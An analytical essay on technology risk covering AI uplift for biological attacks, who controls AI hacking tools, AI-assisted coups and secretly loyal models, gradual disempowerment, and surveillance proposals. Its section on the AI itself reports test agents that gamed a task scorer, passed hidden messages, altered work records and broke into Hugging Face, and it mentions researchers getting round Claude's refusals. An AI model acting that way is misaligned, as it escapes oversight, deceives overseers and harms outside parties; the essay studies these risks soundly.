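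Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated how many novices would succeed, and apparently how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be careful with similar predictions about attackers.

A later analysis that combined all five tasks in the trial estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But over the eight weeks they became less convinced that it was helping them, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

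A modest gain on each task could add up if an attacker had to complete many of them. Suppose that a novice has a 20 per cent chance at each of five independent steps, and AI raises this to 28 per cent. His chance of completing all five rises more than fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.17 per cent, but he would still almost certainly fail. Whether this increase matters depends on how many people try. The trial showed no such build-up, since the same analysis estimated only about a 1.3-fold benefit for the whole core sequence, but that estimate was also very uncertain.

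The trial omitted some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. In other ways a real attacker would have it easier, because he could take years instead of eight weeks, work with others and practise in his spare time, none of which the trial allowed. Even so, nine novices finished the core sequence, five without any help from AI.

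### Is inexperience a lasting protection?

The sceptics' case depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. On this view, chatbots mostly provide written instructions, and a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, considers the effect of present chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* article. He adds that specialised biological models could change this. Chan and colleagues also report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

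The trial seems to support the sceptics, but its result may not hold for newer models. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held people back. It also finds that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. If participants failed because they followed bad instructions, novices may already have a better chance of success than they did during the trial. Better models might not help much if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. Only another trial could show whether better advice leads to more successes.

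Some biologists think people rely too much on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Many thousands of students learn these skills every year, so a barrier that stops a complete beginner may not stop a graduate. Machines could also replace some manual work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly.

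Rare motives protect a society better than rare skills in one respect, because new software can spread skills but doesn't make people want to kill millions. But rare motives are enough only while few people have access. Suppose a technique spreads from 1,000 specialists to 10 million amateurs, each a hundred times less likely than a specialist to carry out a successful attack. The number of actors has grown 10,000-fold, so the total risk is still a hundred times higher. In Sotos's first example, civilisation would then have a 50% chance of lasting seven years instead of 690, even though nobody had become more malicious.

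Falling barriers are therefore the most important part of the argument, but this doesn't show how far they have fallen. No technique yet exists that any one of 10 million people could use to end civilisation. Present evidence suggests that AI has made the knowledge much easier to get and the physical work perhaps a little easier. This makes Aum's failure less reassuring, but it doesn't justify the lower rows of Sotos's table.

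### Skilled groups and insiders

Trained biologists may be a greater worry than novices, because they can tell when a chatbot is wrong and think of the right question to ask, which beginners often can't. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which the leading model correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems in virology, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. Such a model might save a capable team weeks of work, though the test doesn't show that it could run an experiment.

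Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told The Guardian that when people with expertise use AI, it amplifies their expertise instead of replacing it. According to Digi24, experts regard this as the more immediate danger. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways round the restrictions after the models refused their first requests. In one case they wanted to plan experiments to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone don't show what the researchers intended.

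Chan and colleagues point out that AI helps different attackers in different ways. A lone attacker mainly gains information and still has to do the work, while an organised group can divide the work among its members and put the same information to better use. An insider at a laboratory already has the training, equipment and access, so he may need very little help, and safeguards on a chatbot would hardly affect him.

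Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory that worked on defence against biological weapons, but he died before the case could be tested in court. American laboratories must now assess staff who work with dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies also check those staff. Bostrom sees two gaps in this system. Other countries have laxer rules, so an attacker can go elsewhere, and the rules mostly control samples of dangerous organisms, while information and technology increasingly matter more.

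## How the risks change with who controls the technology

American rules for laboratory staff are based on the idea that the same bacterium can be safe with one scientist and dangerous with another. The same is true of most powerful technologies. A hospital can test its own network with a program that breaks into computers, but a gang could use the same program to lock the hospital out of its patients' records. Whether the program is safe depends on who has it, what they want and who could stop them. A technology's controller is whoever can decide what people do with it, which might be one body, a few rivals, everyone, the technology itself, or no one in particular.

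The risks of some technologies depend little on who controls them. Smoke alarms are harmless in nearly anyone's hands, and the easy nukes Bostrom imagines would ruin any large society that had them. Most of the technologies that worry people fall between these extremes, and their risks depend more on who controls them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this point to safety research, arguing that people can misuse every technical advance in AI safety, so its effect depends on the society that receives it. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build a dangerous AI. Methods for seeing how a model works inside help developers find faults, but also help them build stronger models sooner. Like Nielsen, Critch thinks advances in alignment tend to speed up AI development. He doesn't think this is always bad, since a long delay might let computing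 power build up for a later AI to exploit all at once. He advises researchers to work out who will use their ideas, and for what, before assuming the ideas will help.

Some researchers reply that obedient AI is still worth having. If the main danger is an AI that obeys nobody, obedience lowers the total risk even though some people will give terrible orders. This argument may well be right, but it depends on how dangerous those people are, which is the sort of social judgement Critch is asking for. Others would aim AI at human flourishing instead of at anybody's orders. Critch shares that aim, but thinks researchers can't check whether their work serves it without some idea of how governments and businesses will use the results.

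Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, makes a similar point with two thought experiments. In the first, everybody wakes up tomorrow a thousand times cleverer. Present laws and customs would probably fail, because many people would start to exploit loopholes that nobody is now clever enough to use. Krueger allows that people might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. In the second, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times cleverer. Both cases resemble worlds where technical alignment has succeeded. In the first world, each AI is loyal to its user, which might end in something like anarchy. In the second, AI is loyal to its developer, which would concentrate power in very few hands.

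Today's commercial models mix the two kinds of loyalty, since they follow the user's instructions within limits that the developer sets. Putting the extra intelligence into people instead of machines would not help much. Nielsen thinks brain implants and genetic enhancement, which some people recommend as a way to keep up with AI, would probably make catastrophic inventions more likely. The company that made the implants might also be able to reshape its customers' thoughts.

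### One capability, five kinds of control

AI that finds and exploits flaws in software is a good test case, because it already exists and both attackers and defenders want it.

| Who controls it | Leading risk | A measure that helps | A measure that backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | It seizes power | Outside audits and several suppliers | Secrecy that shuts out overseers as well as thieves |
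| A few rivals | War, perhaps by mistake | An agreement to leave nuclear command systems alone | Hoarding flaws for use in a crisis |
| Everyone | Small groups attack hospitals or power stations | Repairing flaws before attackers have the same tools | Limits on defenders that outlast the attackers' disadvantage |
| The AI itself | It does damage that nobody ordered | Few permissions, and monitoring that can stop it | Wide automatic powers for the sake of fast defence |
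| Many competing organisations | People lose control without anyone intending it | Rules that bind every competitor at once | A pause by the most careful company alone |

A measure can reduce the risk when one group controls the technology but increase it when another does. Giving more people access to the technology makes it harder for one body to dominate the rest, but easier for a criminal to get it. Automatic defences protect a hospital from criminals, but they also give an unreliable AI more ways to do damage.

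### One controller

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained for authorised security research. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. Nobody had previously known about 588 of them. OpenAI reported its findings to the kernel's maintainers and proposed repairs. A controller with other aims could have kept the flaws secret and used them to read its opponents' messages or silence broadcasters during a coup.

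Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in 2025 how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Coups have always needed helpers, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

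One way to gain or keep power is to replace human helpers with loyal AI, as a permanent dictatorship might. A president or a general could do this gradually, and each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money.

Another route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve him while it appeared to serve the company's customers. The model would behave well in tests, so an army might put it in charge of military robots. If the company used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them, and later engineers might never know.

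The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or a government might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, designing weapons and breaking into computers. They could gain power step by step until they were strong enough for a coup. The ability to break into computers matters most here, because they could use it to learn their opponents' plans and might be able to take over other people's weapons.

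Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid such uses in rules that also bind their own leaders, and to let auditors look for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their strongest systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Strict secrecy can instead concentrate control. A government afraid of foreign spies might move all the work into one closed project. That would make the model harder to steal, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice what the project's director was doing with it.

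The argument has weak points. Replacing an army requires AI that can do nearly everything soldiers do, and generals who are willing to hand over the weapons. A program that finds flaws in Linux can't hold a street. Exclusive access also has to last, and if other companies have similar systems a few months later, the plotters' opponents can use them to defend themselves. (A few months could be enough, however, since a coup may take only days.)

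The plotter would also have to trust his own AI. Once he had dismissed the human soldiers, nobody could restrain the system if it turned out to have aims different from his, and it might keep the power it had seized. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead, and the public would lose whether he or his AI ended up in charge. None of this is a forecast, but the remedies are easiest to put in place before anyone has automated an army.

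### A few rivals

Two or three governments with this capability could restrain one another, because each could expose or resist another's attempt to dominate. They could also start a war. A government that believes its rival can blind its radar or cut off its missile crews is under pressure to strike first, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, even if the rival has no plan to do either.

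Software flaws add to the pressure because they don't last. A secret way into an enemy's air defences works only until the enemy repairs the flaw, and AI that searches constantly will find the flaw sooner. A flaw with a 10 per cent chance of being repaired each month has only about a 28 per cent chance of surviving the year. In a crisis, a general who knows of such a flaw may want to use it before it is repaired.

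Others can also exploit software flaws that a government keeps secret for its own use. The American National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could use it. Its method for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used that method to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

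An agreement between two rival states not to break into each other's nuclear command systems would reduce the danger of war, but neither side could easily verify it, since spying and preparing an attack begin with the same break-in. Backup communications that don't depend on networked computers would also reduce the danger. Each side could also use its AI to repair its own systems, which would make it less afraid of the other without threatening anyone.

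### Everyone

Misuse by small groups becomes more likely as more people gain access to a technology, so OpenAI has given different people different versions of its models. In August it split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers and gave the higher tier a more advanced model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

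GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI had paused it a month earlier because it had triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Astra refuses some requests for help with attacks. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and released it first to selected customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Early users include Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

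These restrictions protect people only until somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will "soon" match the abilities of OpenAI's models. It gives no date, and a company may have its own reasons to say its rivals are close behind. But if "soon" means months, restricting access gives defenders only a temporary advantage.

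The outcome then depends on how defenders use the time. Suppose that open models catch up in nine months and a water company needs a year to find and replace its vulnerable equipment. The company is exposed for three months if it gets the restricted model at once, but for seven if it has to wait four months for approval. OpenAI's $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services therefore makes sense alongside the restrictions, provided that approval is quick.

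Some security researchers say the limits already do harm. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, leaves them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. It also reports a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux search, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. A successful criminal gang could afford such a search if it had the model. However, most of the evidence for what GPT-6 Cyber can do comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified little of it.

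Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, defends open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. This is a personal estimate, and his business depends on openness. But open models let defenders work without a company's permission. This matters most once attackers have equally good tools, and least while a restricted model is well ahead of anything attackers can download.

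### The AI itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a program in which an AI model takes a series of actions by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

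OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the service failed in early July, engineers rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

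OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at its offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They had also read a published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many then tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and this was the most common reason they gave for joining.

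OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, not take over the world. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though some did try to alter the records of their work. The investigation was narrow, since it dealt almost entirely with one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. But it is good evidence that AI can do serious damage without a malicious user or a grand plan of its own. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented this damage, because no customer was involved.

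Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, though a worrying one. The paper recommends asking where people will use a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, then limiting its access and permissions to what the task requires, none of which depends on understanding an AI's motives. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that needed a connection only to download software.

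Monitoring also helps if somebody acts on it. In its technical report, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. The company has since promised more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Training seems to have improved as well. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor.

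Even at this low rate, there would be about a 57 per cent chance that at least one of 1,200 independent runs went out of bounds. The agents in July were not independent, because what one discovered soon spread to all of them. If a company let such agents repair or shut down any computer on its network so that they could respond to attackers instantly, an agent that went out of bounds would have the same powers.

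### Many organisations in competition

OpenAI may have missed the warnings partly because it was rushing. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in Fortune, describes an industry where security checks compete with release dates. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to supervise them, so people may see the scores rise without seeing what the models are learning. The article cites more than 100 incidents in which agents reportedly escaped their limits and attacked outside organisations.

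Krueger explains why companies would take such risks. A badly aligned system is useless, so nobody deploys it. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, which gives companies a strong incentive to release it too early. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The owner would get all the money, while other people would bear nearly all the risk. One such launch would probably do no harm, but a million of them would together have a 63 per cent chance of ending humanity.

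Competition also discourages human supervision. Suppose several companies sell AI that repairs software, and one has an engineer approve each change. Her review takes days, while a rival's system finishes in seconds, so customers under attack will choose the rival. After some years, the software that runs banks and power stations might consist largely of code that no person has read. People could then no longer change those systems without help from the AI, even though no attack had caused this.

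*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to the whole of society. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without human work. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour.

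If AI does the work more cheaply, this connection weakens, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people have less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon do. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Organisations that insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to those that don't. The companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

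People might grow richer at first, even as they lost control of most of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while the share people controlled fell from nearly all to a fifth, they would be about twice as rich as before, but four-fifths of economic activity would serve purposes other than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so that people can no longer afford even necessities.

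Earlier machines made most people better off, but they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. AI might do the rest as well. People would probably notice this happening, but the governments and media they would use to resist it would be under the same pressures.

Another objection is that machines have owners, who are people with wants of their own. An economy without workers might therefore still serve people, though perhaps only a few, which would be closer to rule by one controller than to rule by nobody. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for its owners to oversee. That is possible, but owners who can't follow every decision may still be able to tell whether they are getting what they asked for.

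States also look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well in most democracies, largely because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it was already a democracy and still needed its citizens' work. Some Gulf monarchies, which rely mainly on oil and foreign labour, give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. These cases suggest that people who lose their economic leverage can stay comfortable for a long time, and that the rights they hold beforehand matter a great deal.

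Companies can also resist competitive pressure. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cited security problems when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and it suspended training of its most advanced systems. Such a pause can backfire if customers move to a less careful company. A rule requiring every supplier to keep engineers who understand its software and can take over from the AI would raise costs for all of them, but no supplier would have a reason to drop the precaution first. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a believable account of how people could lose influence, but much less reason to think that they would fail to stop it.

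### How many holders would be safest?

In a toy model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, spreading a powerful technology among more holders raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk of domination. Suppose that *n* separate bodies hold the technology, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophic misuse. Suppose also that the annual risk of one of them coming to dominate everybody else is 5 per cent divided by *n*, because more holders can resist it. The total risk, in per cent a year, is then about 0.1*n* + 5/*n*.

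| Holders | Misuse | Domination | Total risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.25% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The total risk is lowest where the two risks are equal, at the square root of 5 ÷ 0.1, or about seven holders. Because of the square root, the best number of holders changes more slowly than the risks do. If the domination risk were four times as high, the best number would only double, to about 14. If each holder were a hundred times less likely to misuse the technology, the best number would rise tenfold, to about 70.

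Even with seven holders, the best number, this society would have only about a 24 per cent chance of surviving a century, so choosing the right number of holders is not enough. If better defences and oversight made both risks ten times smaller, seven would still be the best number, but the annual risk would fall to 0.14 per cent and the chance of surviving the century would rise to about 87 per cent.

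The most important omission is war between the holders. Seven holders form 21 pairs. If each pair added a 0.05 per cent annual risk of a catastrophic war, the total annual risk with seven holders would rise to nearly 2.5 per cent. The safest number of holders would then drop to four, with a total risk just under 2 per cent. The risk for each pair could be far higher where rivals can strike first and escape retaliation.

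The model also makes no distinction between holders, though seven elected governments are not the same as seven criminal gangs. Some of the seven might join forces, in which case they would restrain one another less than seven independent holders would. The model leaves out damage by the AI itself and the gradual effects of competition, both of which might grow as more organisations competed. It also weights all catastrophes equally. Someone who thought domination only half as bad as catastrophic misuse, because people might one day overthrow the ruler, would prefer five holders to seven.

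Finally, a society may not be able to choose how many people or groups hold the technology. If open-weight models match a restricted model within months, the society can keep the number of holders small only for those months, unless somebody can prevent others from building or copying the technology.

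## Whether surveillance and global government make societies safer

To stop others from building or copying a technology, a government has to know what people in its territory are doing and be able to rely on every other government to do the same. No government can do either reliably today. Bostrom argues that a civilisation would need both abilities to protect itself against dangerous inventions in general, not only the few it foresees.

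He wants states to have preventive policing that could stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, including people whom no punishment would deter. He also wants global governance strong enough to prevent the worst shared disasters, even when a country could gain a great deal by breaking an agreement or refusing to sign it.

### What each remedy would fix

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
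|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (a few people can cause mass destruction) | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| Safe first strike (states gain by attacking) | Little help, and may do harm | Essential |
| Worse global warming (many people each do slight damage) | Ordinary law enforcement is usually enough | Needed to stop states leaving the cost to others |
| Surprising strangelets (a hidden risk of accident) | Little help | Helps if it stops reckless states from trying what careful ones refuse |

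If anyone could destroy a city with household materials, the police would have to notice the preparations to stop an attack. Their chances would depend on how long the preparations took, how visible they were, and whether they looked different from innocent activity. Bostrom thinks that a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable share of such threats.

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, one state's efforts are not enough, because one lax country would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses to monitor its citizens only because its constitution protects their privacy. His argument gives other states a reason to force a democracy to spy on its own people.

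Where states themselves are the danger, a global authority could order them all to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. It might keep a few weapons itself in case a state cheated. Pollution needs less drastic policing because emissions take years to build up to dangerous levels. The police can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment.

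Better surveillance at home could make wars between states worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that its overall effect would be harmful without a reliable way to settle international disputes. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because a state can build up surveillance by itself while global governance requires agreement, and he observes that surveillance is advancing much faster. If surveillance expands before global governance is in place, it could reduce murders but increase the danger from war.

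Even some people who distrust governments find the case for monitoring hard to answer. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) writes that until recently he knew of no very strong argument against libertarianism. He expects technology to keep making large effects, good and bad, easier to produce until one person could destroy everything, and he thinks that among 8 billion people somebody would. He doubts that governments could foresee every technology they needed to restrict. He also thinks defence usually costs more than attack, and recalls the American defence secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would just build more missiles. The option he sees remaining is close monitoring of everybody, especially officials, and he ends by asking his readers for a better idea.

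His argument works if attacks become cheap and no affordable defence exists. That may be true of missiles, but it is less clear for diseases whose spread could be slowed by clean indoor air.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In it, everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI identifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police.

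People may take the tag off only in places with other sensors, which include most buildings. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigator needs to see them. Both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

He writes that if the system cost about $140 a person each year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't say how he measures GDP. When he published this in 2019, the claim was true at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, but not at market exchange rates. The system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year for 7.7 billion people, which was 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion) and 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (about $87 trillion).

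Growth and inflation have since made the claim true on both measures. For some 8.2 billion people, the system would cost $1.15 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates (roughly $120 trillion) and less than 0.6 per cent at purchasing power (more than $200 trillion). Market rates are better for costing cameras and chips, whose prices are much the same everywhere, while purchasing power is better for officers' wages.

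Poorer countries could also afford less than the world average suggests. In a country that produces $700 per person each year, $140 per person is a fifth of the economy, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system. The officers' wages might be manageable. If AI sent each person's recordings to an officer once a month and each review took five minutes, monitoring 8 billion people would take about four million full-time officers.

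The $140 is an illustration, not an estimate of the system's real cost. Bostrom thinks that if the system worked as advertised, it would probably save money overall at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

### How many innocent people would it catch?

Bostrom also considers what frightened governments might do without a complete system, such as locking up anybody who seemed more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city. He expects that in the world of easy nukes, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The two policies are nearly the same, because among people who each have a 1 per cent chance of being plotters, there are on average 99 innocent people for each guilty one.

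Even this ratio requires an extremely accurate test. Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 out of 8 billion, and a test identifies 99 per cent of them.

| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters caught | Innocent people for each plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 7,920 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 7,920 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 7,920 | about 100 |

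If one person in a million is a plotter, a test that wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. To reach Bostrom's ratio of a hundred to one, its error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000, or to one in 100,000 if only one person in ten million were dangerous. No known test of people's intentions is close to that accurate.

Testing the flagged people again would help if the second test made independent mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag about 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters. But the two tests together would miss 159 plotters, compared with 80 for one test alone. In the world of easy nukes, 80 lost cities might be survivable. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, even one missed plotter could be too many. Two tests that used the same recordings would also tend to make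 the same mistakes, so the second would probably clear fewer innocent people than this calculation suggests.

The Panopticon watches people all the time, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. If its AI assessed everyone once a day and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless people, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day, and a typical person would come under suspicion about once every three years. This would be bearable if an officer only asked people what they were doing, but not if she sent armed police.

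How the state treats suspects therefore matters as much as how accurate the test is. Bostrom mentions that it could merely deny people under weak suspicion the equipment they would need, or make only people on a list wear tags. Tagging the 8 million or so people the 0.1 per cent test flags would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone, and the rest of the world would keep its privacy. But it would do nothing about the plotters the test missed.

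### Why build it before anyone needs it?

Many people would rather wait for a clear danger before accepting such measures. Bostrom doubts that they could act in time. During the Cold War, both sides knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A treaty can also stall because one country may change its mind before another, more reluctant one is ready to sign.

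A surveillance system would also take many years to build, but a society might have only hours or days to react to a new threat. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a popular blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off until an emergency.

A surveillance system kept on standby would be less idle than it sounds. If people could prepare an attack in an afternoon, they would have to be wearing the cameras before a blogger posted the instructions. Citizens would have to trust that nobody was watching through the cameras.

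Julian Sanchez, a writer whom Bostrom quotes, imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which officials switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials fully respected the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to get rid of and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". If such a person had a 1 per cent chance of coming to power each year, the chance of it happening at least once in fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

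One of Bostrom's two replies is that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before the system would operate, and could show each official only the information she needed. He calls this "structured transparency". Suppose five independent bodies must all agree, and each would wrongly consent to an abuse 20 per cent of the time. All five would consent to only 0.03 per cent of abuses. But if each would recognise a real emergency 90 per cent of the time, all five would do so in only 59 per cent of emergencies. Requiring only four of the five to agree would raise that to 92 per cent, but would let through about 0.7 per cent of abuses. This arrangement looks attractive only while the bodies stay independent, and a president who appointed all five could end that independence.

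Bostrom also replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a much worse one in a panic. That is possible, but he acknowledges in a note that the careful project might also inspire governments elsewhere to build systems without the safeguards.

The timing argument is much stronger for preparations that do little harm before they are needed, such as stocks of protective equipment or an agreement on who may declare an emergency. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a tentative reply to Bostrom on an online forum, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance for now, partly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely.

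### Could a tyranny last?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks how likely that is. By his account, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. They didn't need to do most of this killing to stay in power. They were trying to change how people behave, and few people change their whole way of life unless someone threatens them.

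These regimes fell because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices that communist rule required, not because the regimes governed badly. Caplan observes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials, who had the most contact with foreigners, were especially likely to lose faith.

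A totalitarian state could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting itself off, as Albania did. But it would then learn little from other countries and fall behind them, until they could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without losing to a rival.

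For this reason Caplan fears world government much more than surveillance. In his view, better surveillance would help a regime catch dissidents but would probably not make it last any longer. The Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and a reformer at the top brought it down. He worries more about technologies that could keep reformers out of power, such as brain scans that reveal secret doubts, or genetic selection for obedience. Longer lives for leaders would also help a regime last, since Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

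Caplan seems too reassuring about surveillance. Reformers usually need allies before they take power, and have to sound them out in private. Orwell's telescreens might miss those conversations, but if tags recorded every word and AI searched the recordings, a sceptic could be found long before reaching the top. The Panopticon might therefore do some of what Caplan expects from brain scans.

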